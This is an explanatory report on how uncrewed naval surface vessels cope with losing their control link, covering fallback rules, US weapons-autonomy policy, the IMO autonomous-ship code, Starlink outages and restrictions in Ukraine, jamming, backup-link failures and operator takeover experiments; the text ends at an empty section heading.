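The University of Plymouth operates Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy USV that deploys sensors to support anti-submarine work. Its operators connect to it through Starlink. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes the dilemma when Bauza loses contact. If it stops, it delays the operation and drifts with the wind and tide. If it continues, it may hit another vessel or run aground with no operator in control.

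When the prototype vessel Bauza loses contact, image-recognition software takes over and checks the view from its forward camera. Bauza continues its mission unless the software detects an object ahead, in which case it stops travelling and loiters until the operations centre reconnects. The software ran on Bauza during a NATO exercise in 2023.

Basing the vessel's behaviour on its surroundings is better than always drifting or always continuing, but the rule is crude because the vessel responds the same way to any object it detects, whether a seabird or a tanker. A yacht that crosses ahead and disappears within a minute could halt the mission for hours if the link stays down. Stopping may not help if a large ship is approaching, and a forward camera will not show one coming from behind.

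A poor camera image can also lead the vessel to make the riskier choice. Walter and colleagues found that salt on the camera housing and water droplets seemed to make recognition worse, and they noted that the system had no other type of sensor to fall back on. If the software misses a boat because the lens is dirty, Bauza carries on as if the sea were empty. A safer design would slow the vessel when the image is unreadable. The module also protects the vessel only if the operator remembers to activate it, usually soon after launch.

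Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), working in Norway and the United States, tried a finer response in *Foundation models on the bridge*. Their software draws several short routes over clear water on the camera picture, and a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, picks one or tells the vessel to hold position. The aim is to respond to what an object means. For example, a flag that marks a diver calls for a wider berth than its size suggests.

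Christensen and colleagues designed their system for the interval before a remote operator takes over, while the link still works. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower models. The system kept the vessel farther from fires than simple geometric rules did. It would be harder to use after the link is lost, because a USV at 35 knots covers 180 metres in ten seconds and a model that runs in a data centre ashore becomes unavailable.

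### When contact returns

The first heartbeat after a silence may mark the end of an outage or only a brief break in it. If the vessel resumes normal control at once, it may switch in and out of that mode while the operator is halfway through an order. To prevent this, designers can require 30 heartbeats in a row before the vessel resumes normal control. If 5% of heartbeats are lost independently, a run of 30 takes 73 seconds on average. Requiring any 27 of the last 30 instead would usually cut the wait to about half a minute.

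The Modern War Institute article proposes a rule for permissions: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A vessel would lose a permission as soon as the link degraded, but would need fresh evidence to regain it. How much evidence it should need is an open question. The requirement could reasonably vary with the stakes, so that a vessel accepts a change of course after 30 seconds of good contact but approaches another craft only after an operator has reviewed the situation.

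Delayed orders are a separate hazard. An operator who sees no response to an order may send it twice more. The network may hold all three copies and deliver them ten minutes later, when a turn to port would put the vessel on a sandbank. An expiry time lets the vessel discard an order that arrives too late, if its clock agrees with the station's. Numbering the orders lets it ignore copies. The wording of an order also matters, because three copies of "turn 20 degrees to port" turn the vessel 60 degrees, whereas three copies of "steer due west" have the same effect as one.

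The station and the vessel may also have different plans. The station's screen may still show the route from when the link failed, although the vessel has since turned for home. If the operator edits the old route and sends it, the vessel may resume a mission from a point it left an hour ago. When the link returns, the vessel should therefore first report its position, control mode and present route, and what it did while out of contact. The operator can then accept that plan or replace it. This takes time. Christensen and colleagues cite research on inland vessels in which takeovers could need more than 20 seconds even in simplified conditions, so the vessel needs to keep itself safe in the meantime.

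A long outage can also leave two stations commanding the same vessel. Suppose a destroyer's operator loses contact with a USV and asks an operator ashore to take over through another satellite. If the destroyer's link then recovers, both operators may start sending commands. The vessel can prevent this by accepting commands only from the station that holds the current authorisation, and by showing both operators which station that is. The destroyer's operator can then regain control only when the operator ashore hands it over.

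### The American rule on weapons

US policy limits what an armed vessel may do after losing contact. The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once activated.

Under the 2012 edition, if communications degrade or fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The rule does allow a USV to attack a target that the operator selected before the break. If the target's crew surrenders after the link fails, the law of war protects them, but the operator cannot call off the attack.

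The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, its first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon can still engage only targets that an operator has selected, so a weapon designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would not qualify.

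The US Navy can seek approval for a USV weapon that selects its own targets, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon before development, and a similar group to approve it again before it enters service. In May 2025, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, described the directive's 2023 edition as the governing policy. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) also rejects the common belief that US policy requires a "human in the loop".

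The 2023 edition exempts some defensive weapons from this review. Breaking Defense reported that an operator-supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle can qualify if it targets equipment and not people. Supervision means that an operator can override the weapon, which is impossible once the link has failed, so the exemption seems unlikely to cover a USV's weapon after contact is lost. Switching the weapon off at that point would avoid the problem, but an enemy could then disarm the USV by jamming its link.

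### The international code for autonomous ships

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons and does not specify how a vessel should navigate without contact. For civilian shipping, the fullest guidance is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not apply to Seahawk or a GARC.

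Navies could still borrow its way of grading failures. Each ship has an operational envelope, a description of what it can do and under what conditions. If one of two satellite terminals fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If both fail and the ship can no longer operate within its envelope, it enters a fallback state, which its designers define in advance and can test. A contingency plan applies if the ship cannot stay within the limits of the fallback state either, for example if its engine fails while it is holding position.

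The code requires that the fallback response avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. It does not specify whether the ship should drift, hold position or return, or set a timeout in seconds. Depending on the risk, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state. Its approval record lists the conditions for entering each state, any differences between phases of the voyage, and the order in which the states apply. A ship could therefore hold position in open water and anchor near the coast, with both responses decided before it sails.

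The ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it cannot meet this provision over a failed link. The station therefore needs to keep its own count of missed messages from the ship, and its operators need to know in advance what the ship will do so that they can warn nearby traffic or send help to the right place.

The code also covers the case where an intruder takes over the operations centre. Heartbeats cannot detect this because they may continue without a miss. There should be a separate way to shut off the compromised centre's communications and control. Once these are shut off, the ship enters a fallback state unless another location can take control, and contact with the centre resumes only after someone has verified that the centre is secure.

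IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records the view of some governments that the code does not sufficiently address connectivity and needs an analysis of network capacity. According to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

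## Outages, jamming and dependence on satellite providers

A USV that has missed twenty heartbeats in a row can detect that it has lost contact, but not why. The network may be overloaded or down because of a fault, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or the satellite operator may have restricted the vessel's terminal. These causes look the same from on board but call for different responses. Sending less video relieves an overloaded link but does nothing about a restriction. An accidental outage may end if the vessel waits an hour, but a restriction can last for weeks.

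### Too many vehicles on one network

The best documented naval case of satellite link overload is from April 2025, when the US Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones in California and Starlink struggled to give them a solid connection. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, attributes the trouble to the amount of data needed to control several systems at once. The Navy wrote in its safety report on the tests that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load."

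A large group of boats can easily overload a link that serves one boat well. If each video stream takes 1 Mbit/s, as the RoboVaaS project allowed, a boat with two cameras sends 2 Mbit/s and 18 such boats send 36. *FjordLink* reports average uploads of just over 35 Mbit/s through Starlink, so video alone from 18 boats would use up the upload capacity of one shared terminal on a mothership. Giving every boat its own terminal helps, but the boats still share the capacity of the satellites overhead with one another and with other customers nearby. Reuters does not report how many vehicles took part or how much data they sent, so the bottleneck could have been either a shared terminal or the satellites.

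The Navy's safety report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, though Reuters does not describe the faults. These other problems suggest that a different satellite service might not have made the tests succeed.

Starlink connections were also intermittent during another series of Navy tests in the weeks before the August outage. The causes were not immediately clear. An overloaded network can cause dropouts similar to those from a loose terminal cable or a mast blocking the terminal. To tell these causes apart, engineers need records from the boat, the terminal and the satellite network, and SpaceX holds the network records.

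### Two dozen boats adrift

In August 2025 a Starlink outage left two dozen USVs floating without a connection off the California coast and halted a Navy test for almost an hour. Reuters describes the outage as global and says it affected millions of users. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and places it in parts of North America. Either way, the boats lost service and evidently had no backup link.

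The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the test. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department "leverages multiple, robust, resilient systems for ..." Her statement does not explain why one failure could cut off communication with 24 boats, though it may well be true of the department as a whole.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thinks the Navy should accept the risk that a Starlink outage will disrupt an operation, because the service is cheap, commercially available and works almost everywhere. Average availability supports this view. If an hour-long outage in August were the only one in a year, Starlink would have been available 99.99% of the time, which is better than most radios on small boats could achieve. The network also has close to 10,000 satellites and can lose many of them and keep working.

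Clark's argument is strongest when the alternative is no satellite link, and weaker as a reason to do without a second one. An average gives every hour equal weight, but an outage during an attack could do far more harm than one on a quiet patrol. The August outage affected every boat at once, so sending more boats would not have helped.

### Jamming and false positions

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, so that it cannot pick out the intended signal. A nearby jammer can easily overpower a distant satellite because received power falls with the square of the distance. Navigation satellites, such as those of GPS, orbit about 20,000 km up. A transmitter 10 km from a vessel is 2,000 times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives four million times stronger.

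Communications satellites in low orbit are harder to jam. At 500 km the jammer's advantage falls to a factor of 2,500, and a Starlink terminal receives in a narrow beam pointed at the satellite, so it picks up little from near the horizon. The curve of the Earth also protects a vessel from distant jammers on the surface. The radio horizon formula, with the usual allowance for refraction, gives a jammer on a 25-metre mast a range of about 26 km against a boat with a two-metre antenna, and a jammer on an aircraft at 3,000 metres about 230 km.

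The public record of jamming against uncrewed vessels is thin, since neither side gains much by publishing what worked. In the best documented naval case, the October 2022 attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol, Ukrainian drones used Starlink and the link held. A source in Ukraine's defence industry told The Economist that Russian units could jam frequencies and feed drones false GPS coordinates, causing an aircraft to fly at the wrong altitude and crash. According to Mind.ua, which relays the account, the Ukrainians turned to Starlink because its frequencies were difficult for Russian systems to jam. The account does not establish how hard the Russians tried to jam the link during the attack.

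Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, is harder to notice than jamming. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, and the vessel can respond, but a spoofed receiver reports a wrong position as if it were correct. If false signals shift the patrolling USV's reported position by half a metre a second, after an hour the vessel is 1.8 km from where its software places it, perhaps inside waters that the commander had closed. The operator sees nothing wrong, because the map on the destroyer shows the position that the vessel reports and every heartbeat arrives on time.

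The vessel can guard against this by checking its position in other ways. It can estimate its movement from its compass and its speed through the water, but a one-knot current would produce the same half-metre drift, so the estimate alone cannot identify the cause. A radar range to a charted lighthouse or a depth reading that disagrees with the chart is better evidence. These checks may not be available in mid-ocean, where there are no lighthouses and the seabed may be too deep to measure, but there are also fewer hazards there.

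### Why a vessel that transmits can be found

An enemy who cannot jam a link may still be able to use it to find the vessel. A radio signal spreads beyond its intended receiver, and anyone who picks it up with a directional antenna can measure the direction it came from. Bearings taken by two receivers some distance apart cross near the vessel's position. At 30 km, a one-degree error in a bearing amounts to about 520 metres, which is close enough to send an aircraft to look. Encryption does not prevent this, because the listener does not need to decode the message.

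Radar gives a vessel away at even longer range. The vessel's radar relies on an echo, which has to travel out and back, while a listener needs only the far stronger outward signal. A listener can therefore often detect the radar well before the radar can detect the listener.

A satellite terminal is harder to find than an ordinary radio because it points most of its power at the sky, and a listener near the surface receives only what leaks out sideways. An aircraft overhead is better placed to detect the signal. UUVs that use acoustic modems have a similar problem, because a hydrophone can pick up a message that the crew meant for a relay.

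A vessel that transmits less often gives an adversary fewer signals to detect, but its operator takes longer to notice a lost link. A heartbeat every second means 86,400 transmissions a day, while a report every ten minutes means 144. At the slower rate, three missed reports take half an hour, and a vessel moving at ten knots covers five nautical miles in that time.

A vessel can also listen without transmitting. A commander can broadcast a change of orders to a silent USV, much as navies do for submarines, but will not know whether the USV received it. Starlink is unsuitable for this because its terminals must transmit to stay connected. Ukraine and Russia are both trying long-range surface drones that receive commands through an optical fibre instead. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*, a fibre would remove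 the need for radio near the target, if engineers can make it work. There would then be no control signal to detect or jam, although the fibre could presumably break.

### What a provider can switch off

A navy controls the radios it buys, but its satellite terminals depend on a company to carry each message, and the company can refuse service by account, location or speed. The best documented naval example of such a decision was made against Russia.

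Russia had built copies of Ukraine's sea drones and planned a major campaign with them in 2026. In February SpaceX began registering Starlink terminals in Ukraine to individual government identity numbers and refusing service to all other terminals in the region. Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026* reports that SpaceX acted at Kyiv's request. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications specialist then advising the Defence Ministry, said the decision stopped the Russian campaign before it began. He told reporters that Starlink had turned out to be "the only viable communication channel for USVs off the Ukrainian coast," UNITED24 Media reported.

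The block seems to have delayed the Russian campaign and made it smaller, but "collapsed" is probably too strong, and an adviser on the Ukrainian side has some reason to overstate the effect. In June 2026 Beskrestnov himself reported that Russian boats with illicit Starlink terminals had attacked the Odesa coast. Ukrainian forces destroyed all the boats. The Maritime Executive reports that some Russian units were paying Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them. Even so, a private company did more to hold back these boats than any publicly documented jammer.

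Around 30 September 2022, in the first year of the war, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, ordered a Starlink shutdown that cut off Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. Three people familiar with the order believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, according to Reuters' account in Insurance Journal (2025). That was a land battle, but sea drones use the same antennas. In Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, explains that the antennas help operators guide sea drones and watch video to classify targets. Losing service therefore leaves operators without this means of steering the drones and identifying targets.

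In February 2023, Naval News' *Starlink Limits Ukraine's Maritime Drones At Time Of New Russian Threat* (2023) warned that a new limit on Starlink might stop Ukraine from using its sea drones. Ukraine kept using them, though restrictions by location also continued. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk allowed Ukraine to use Starlink on its own territory, including Russian-occupied regions, but restricted it inside Russia. If the restriction extends to Russian waters, a boat could have a good link off Crimea and lose it on the way to a port on the Russian mainland.

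The US Navy is a more powerful customer, but it has also had reason to worry. The boats in the August 2025 test were meant for a possible conflict with China. Marine Link notes that in 2024 the congressman Mike Gallagher wrote to Musk, concerned that SpaceX was withholding service from US personnel in Taiwan, possibly in breach of contract. SpaceX disputed this, and Reuters could not establish whether the company has since provided the service.

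### The speed limits of late 2026

In October 2026 SpaceX imposed a speed limit on the satellite connections of Ukraine's forces. Ukraine's military uses Starshield, a secure version of Starlink managed by the US Department of Defense. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that after the February block on Russian users, ordinary terminals in the war zone began to lose their connection above about 70 km/h. The special military accounts were exempt, which let Ukrainian drones fly faster without losing their connection.

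The exemption disappeared in the early hours of 14 October. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* gives the times, and two later reports of 12 November, Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, and 24 Канал's *Ми недовго раділи* (2026), cover the limit's return:

| From | Limit on Ukraine's military accounts | In knots |
|---|---|---|
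| Before 14 October | none recorded; links held at nearly 470 km/h | 254 |
| 14 October, 1:43 a.m. | 60 km/h | 32 |
| 14 October, 8:13 p.m. | 161 km/h | 87 |
| 24 October | none | – |
| Shortly before 12 November | 161 km/h | 87 |

At first, units reported different speed limits, from about 72 to 161 km/h. UNITED24 Media attributes the differences to a delay of two or three minutes between exceeding the limit and losing the connection. A drone that was still accelerating would have reached a higher speed by the time its link dropped.

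Beskrestnov said that Ukraine's forces received no warning of the speed limit and that it disrupted a number of missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Militarnyi reported that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House, but in late October Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, still considered it unclear who had authorised the limit. When the limit returned in November, Beskrestnov suggested that the American side might cite the terms of Ukraine's military service plan. Germany pays for that contract, which runs until April 2027, but neither Germany nor Ukraine could keep the service running at full speed.

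Ukrainian accounts of the damage are about aircraft, namely attack drones, interceptors that chase jet-powered Russian drones, and helicopters that hunt slower ones. UNITED24 Media also reports that successful strikes on Russian supply routes fell sharply on the first day. None of these accounts mentions a sea drone losing contact.

Given the speeds involved, boats were probably affected much less. The 161 km/h limit is far above what a small USV can reach. The 60 km/h limit could have affected a boat at 35 knots (65 km/h), but it lasted only eighteen and a half hours, and a boat cruising at 25 knots would have stayed well below it. Because disconnection was delayed, a boat at 35 knots would also have travelled two or three kilometres before losing its link. Sea drones on ordinary accounts already faced a limit of about 38 knots. The effect on sea drones in October was therefore probably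 small, although a lower limit or a ban by area would affect them just as easily.

### What Ukraine could use instead

On the first day of the Starlink restrictions, a source in Ukraine's Defence Ministry told NV that the forces were checking and using backup channels, but did not name the channels (*Ukraine's Defense Ministry contacts U.S., SpaceX and NATO partners over Starlink restrictions*, 2026). Full speed was back by 24 October, as the defence minister confirmed in RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*, so the forces had only ten days to test the backups before November.

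OneWeb, a Franco-British network of more than 600 satellites, is the closest to a ready substitute for Starlink. Experts in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) judged it unsuited to the front line, partly because Ukraine would have to replace its Starlink terminals. Averre writes that OneWeb terminals are heavy and cost up to $10,000, and that even the portable military model weighs about nine kilograms.

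These objections are serious for a soldier or a small aircraft, but less so for a boat. A Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds, so nine kilograms would take up about 2% of its payload, and $10,000 is a small part of the price of most military USVs. Navies would still face the cost of the service, which Averre calls prohibitive, and would have to keep a terminal on a small boat pointed at satellites in rough seas. OneWeb may still be a better second link for navies than its reputation in Ukraine suggests.

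Other projects were too early in development to support a military campaign in 2026. OBRIA NANO, the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network, reached orbit on 1 October, and its makers announced a successful test on 27 October. The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia agreed with Ukraine's Defence Ministry to explore another network, but they expect their first communications satellites in 2028. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its IRIS² network until 2029.

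By December, Ukraine was "finding workarounds" for Starlink, according to a headline (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). It is less clear which ones were in regular use. In mid-November, a National Guard officer mentioned Russian claims that Ukraine had found a Starlink substitute for its long-range strikes, but would only say "if this is true" (24 Канал, 2026, *Обмежили швидкість до 161 км/год*). A large Ukrainian arms maker was rethinking its reliance on Starlink, though every alternative had "massive drawbacks" (Altman, 2026, *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*). This reporting does not establish that any Ukrainian sea drone had switched to another satellite network by December.

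### Backups that fail together

Vessels usually guard against losing a link by carrying a second one. If each link is available 98% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down for 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of the time. On a thirty-day patrol, the second link cuts the expected time without contact from 14.4 hours to about 17 minutes.

The gain depends on the word "independently". In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly separate components together. If such an event is present for a fraction c of the time, and each of n links is otherwise down for a fraction u, then:

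availability = (1 − c) × (1 − uⁿ)

However many links the vessel carries, its availability cannot rise above 1 − c. With a shared cause present 1% of the time, the results are:

| Links, each otherwise available 98% of the time | Shared cause | Availability | Time without contact in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 98% | 14.4 hours |
| Two | none | 99.96% | 17 minutes |
| Two | 1% of the time | 98.96% | 7.5 hours |
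| Three | 1% of the time | just under 99% | 7.2 hours |
| Two | 0.5% of the time | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |

When two links share a cause of failure, adding a third reduces downtime by only about 17 minutes a month, while halving the downtime from that cause saves more than three and a half hours. A navy with two links will therefore usually gain more by finding out what they have in common than by buying a third.

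Two Starlink terminals protect a boat if one breaks or a mast blocks one antenna's view, but they would not have helped in August 2025, when the whole service was down. An ordinary Starlink account is a poor backup for a Starshield account because SpaceX provides both. A OneWeb terminal would have provided an independent link that day. In the long run, though, OneWeb partly depends on SpaceX, because OneWeb's owner plans to launch its next 32 satellites on a SpaceX rocket. If SpaceX refused to launch them, vessels would not lose service immediately, but the network could run short of satellites some years later.

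A radio link to a nearby destroyer depends less on a satellite service, provided that the operator is on the destroyer. If the operator is ashore and the destroyer relays messages through Starlink, one outage can break both the radio route and the direct satellite link.

Shared equipment inside the vessel is easier to overlook. A radio and a satellite terminal from different makers may draw power from the same battery through the same fuse. If that supply fails 1% of the time, the pair has the 98.96% availability in the table, and better devices could not raise it above 99%. Separate batteries help less if one engine charges both. The antennas may stand on one mast, and both links may run through one computer that restarts after a faulty software update. Some radios also take their timing from satellite navigation, so an enemy who jams GPS may disrupt the link as well as the vessel's positioning.

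The failure of one link can overload another, even if the two are otherwise independent. Suppose a group of boats sends 30 Mbit/s of video by satellite and keeps a 20 Mbit/s radio in reserve. When the satellite service fails, all the boats switch to the radio at once and overload it. They can avoid this by dropping most of their video as they switch.

The calculation also assumes that failures are random, but enemies and governments can choose when to cause them. A shared cause of failure that is present 1% of the time in peacetime may be present for the whole first day of a war, and peacetime availability records cannot show how often it will be present in wartime. A crew can still test for shared causes at the pier by disconnecting one battery, one antenna cable or one satellite account at a time and seeing which links stay up.

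## Delay, attention and how many vessels one operator can supervise

A data link that never drops can still be too slow for steering. An operator who steers a USV through its camera sees a delayed picture, and the operator's commands are delayed too. If the round-trip delay is 0.6 seconds, roughly that of a geostationary satellite link including the delay from video equipment, the picture is about 0.3 seconds old when it appears on the screen, and each command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the boat.

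Suppose a floating log comes into view ahead of a USV making 35 knots, or 18 metres a second. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the log, choose a direction and move the joystick, 2.1 seconds pass before the boat starts to turn. It travels about 38 metres in that time, five times the length of a Corsair.

| Round-trip delay | Distance before the boat responds, at 35 knots | At 5 knots |
|---|---|---|
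| 0.05 s | 28 m | 4 m |
| 0.6 s | 38 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 63 m | 9 m |
| 5 s | 117 m | 17 m |

At 35 knots, switching from the geostationary link to a low-orbit one with a 0.05-second round trip cuts only ten metres from the 38 metres travelled, because the operator's reaction time accounts for 27 of them. Slowing the vessel reduces the distance far more.

### Why people overcorrect

Delay also makes ordinary steering less accurate. Suppose the operator wants to turn 20 degrees to starboard and the boat turns at 10 degrees a second. The operator centres the rudder as soon as the screen shows the new heading, but the boat turns for another 0.6 seconds before the command takes effect and goes 6 degrees too far. If the operator steers back using the same method, the boat goes 6 degrees too far the other way, and it will keep weaving unless the operator changes method.

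Gentler steering reduces the problem. At 5 degrees a second the overshoot is only 3 degrees. Control theory gives an exact limit for an idealised operator who turns the boat at k degrees a second for each degree of error on the screen. If the delay is τ seconds, the weaving dies out only when:

k × τ < π/2, or about 1.57

The boat settles without overshooting only when k × τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a 0.6-second delay, the operator can start correcting a 10-degree error at up to about 6 degrees a second. With a three-second delay, the limit is 1.2 degrees a second. A real boat is slow to start and stop turning, which lowers these limits further.

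Even short delays cause errors in the laboratory. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people use a mouse to hit targets on a screen while the computer delayed the cursor's response. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and the error rate was 214% higher. A USV, unlike a cursor, keeps moving after the operator's hand stops, so these percentages do not apply to it directly.

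People change their method when the delay is longer. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who worked a remote mechanical hand through delays of about one to three seconds. These operators made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. This prevents overcorrection because the operator never acts on an out-of-date picture, but every step adds a full delay. For a task with 12 small movements, a delay of 0.6 seconds adds about 7 seconds. An acoustic round trip to a UUV 10 km away takes more than 13 seconds, which adds over two and a half minutes to the same task.

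The method also assumes that the craft does not move while the operator waits. A one-knot current moves a boat about 2.5 metres in five seconds, which is enough to push the hull onto a swimmer it has come to rescue. At 35 knots the boat covers 90 metres in that time.

A control station can partly compensate for delay by drawing the boat where it should be now, based on its last report and the commands sent since. This works well for the boat's own movement, but it cannot show a floating log that had not yet come into the camera's view. It also works better when the delay is constant. If the delay varies between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the station can hold back the early messages so that everything arrives 0.8 seconds late. This makes the link slower, but the operator can learn to allow for a constant delay.

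### Watching instead of steering

Supervisory control removes most of this difficulty because onboard software corrects the heading many times a second without using the link. When the operator orders the USV to approach within a mile of a fishing boat, the USV travels at most 11 metres during a 0.6-second delay, a small distance on a journey of several miles.

The drawback is that the operator loses situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) uses the standard three-part definition: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. On the patrol, the operator perceives a slow radar contact, understands that it is a fishing boat with its nets out, and projects that it will cross the USV's path in six minutes. Someone who is steering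 picks up much of this because every turn requires a look around, but a supervisor may go an hour without a reason to look.

When the software requests help, the supervisor therefore has to find out which vessel needs it, where that vessel is, what is around it and what task the software was carrying out before choosing a manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships, found that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. They distinguish a backup operator, who follows the situation and decides whether to step in, from a standby operator, who waits for a request from the system. The standby operator can do other work but knows less about the situation when the request comes.

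On a crewed ship, the officer leaving the watch briefs the one taking over. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* points out that an officer who relieves an autonomous system gets no such briefing and must get all information from the system itself. If its displays leave something out, the officer may misread what the ship is about to do.

Ship captains regularly face something similar when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about these calls. On average, the captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. A few estimated that they needed as long as ten minutes in an emergency. The estimates were almost unrelated to how long a captain had served.

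When the captains recalled their most stressful call, they reported taking an average of 3.1 minutes out of about eight available. They rated the junior officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 such cases. They rated the bridge's automatic alarms and messages as effective in only 18, and a USV's operator has to rely on alarms and messages alone.

These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console does not have to make. However, a destroyer's officer who looks after a USV alongside other duties may be in a situation closer to the captain's than to the console operator's. A USV at 35 knots travels more than three kilometres in three minutes.

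### Twenty seconds or sixty

A simulator experiment in Trondheim, Norway, tested takeovers directly by having 32 people supervise either one simulated vessel or three. Sixteen were licensed navigators and 16 regularly played video games. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, and *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same one.

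The simulated vessels were copies of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal. The ferry moved at 3 knots and could avoid one boat by itself, but not two. When the first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. To prevent a collision, the participant had to press a button to take control and then steer clear with a joystick.

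Before the critical moment, participants had watched the ferries cross by themselves for either 5 or 30 minutes. They then had either 20 or 60 seconds before the collision, and the screen either warned them or did not. Cheng and colleagues report how many took control in time:

| Time available | One ferry, with warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, with warning | Three ferries, no warning |
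|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

When they had a minute to respond, all participants took control in time, even with three ferries and no warning. All ten collisions before a takeover occurred in the 20-second condition. The available time had by far the clearest statistical effect (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035).

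Each percentage comes from only a handful of trials, so the 0% in the last column does not mean that the task is impossible. Participants with three ferries had 15 boats to monitor in the canal, whereas those with one had fewer than ten, so some of the extra failures may have come from the traffic rather than the number of ferries.

Averaged across the table, removing the warning raised the failure rate from about 6% to 31%. Going from one ferry to three, with the heavier traffic, raised it by the same amount. A navy that wants each operator to supervise more vessels might therefore benefit a lot from software that detects its own problems and reports them early.

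Pressing the button in time did not guarantee a good result. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of the ferry and the boat, about 15 metres. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. They estimated that only 12% of the steering that followed was adequate, under a strict standard that required participants to stay outside that distance from both boats and to have and follow a plan for avoiding them.

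The half-hour of watching made participants more bored, but Veitch and colleagues found only minor effects on performance. This should reassure a navy only a little, because a watch at sea commonly lasts several hours. The navigators did no better overall than the gamers, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 16.

The times matter more than the distances when applying these results to faster craft. The ferry covers about 93 metres in a minute, whereas a USV at 35 knots covers 1,080. If another ship is approaching head-on at 20 knots, the gap between them shrinks by 1.7 kilometres in that minute. The USV's software would have to detect at that range that it could not handle the situation, or slow down to give the operator more time. The operator may need more than 60 seconds in a more complicated setting than a canal.

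The Trondheim experiment varied five factors, but not link quality. Research often separates operator performance from link quality. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly covered communication with a remote operation centre. A two-second delay would cut the operator's 20 seconds to 18, and a poor picture would probably take away more time, but the Trondheim results cannot show how much.

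### More ships and more work

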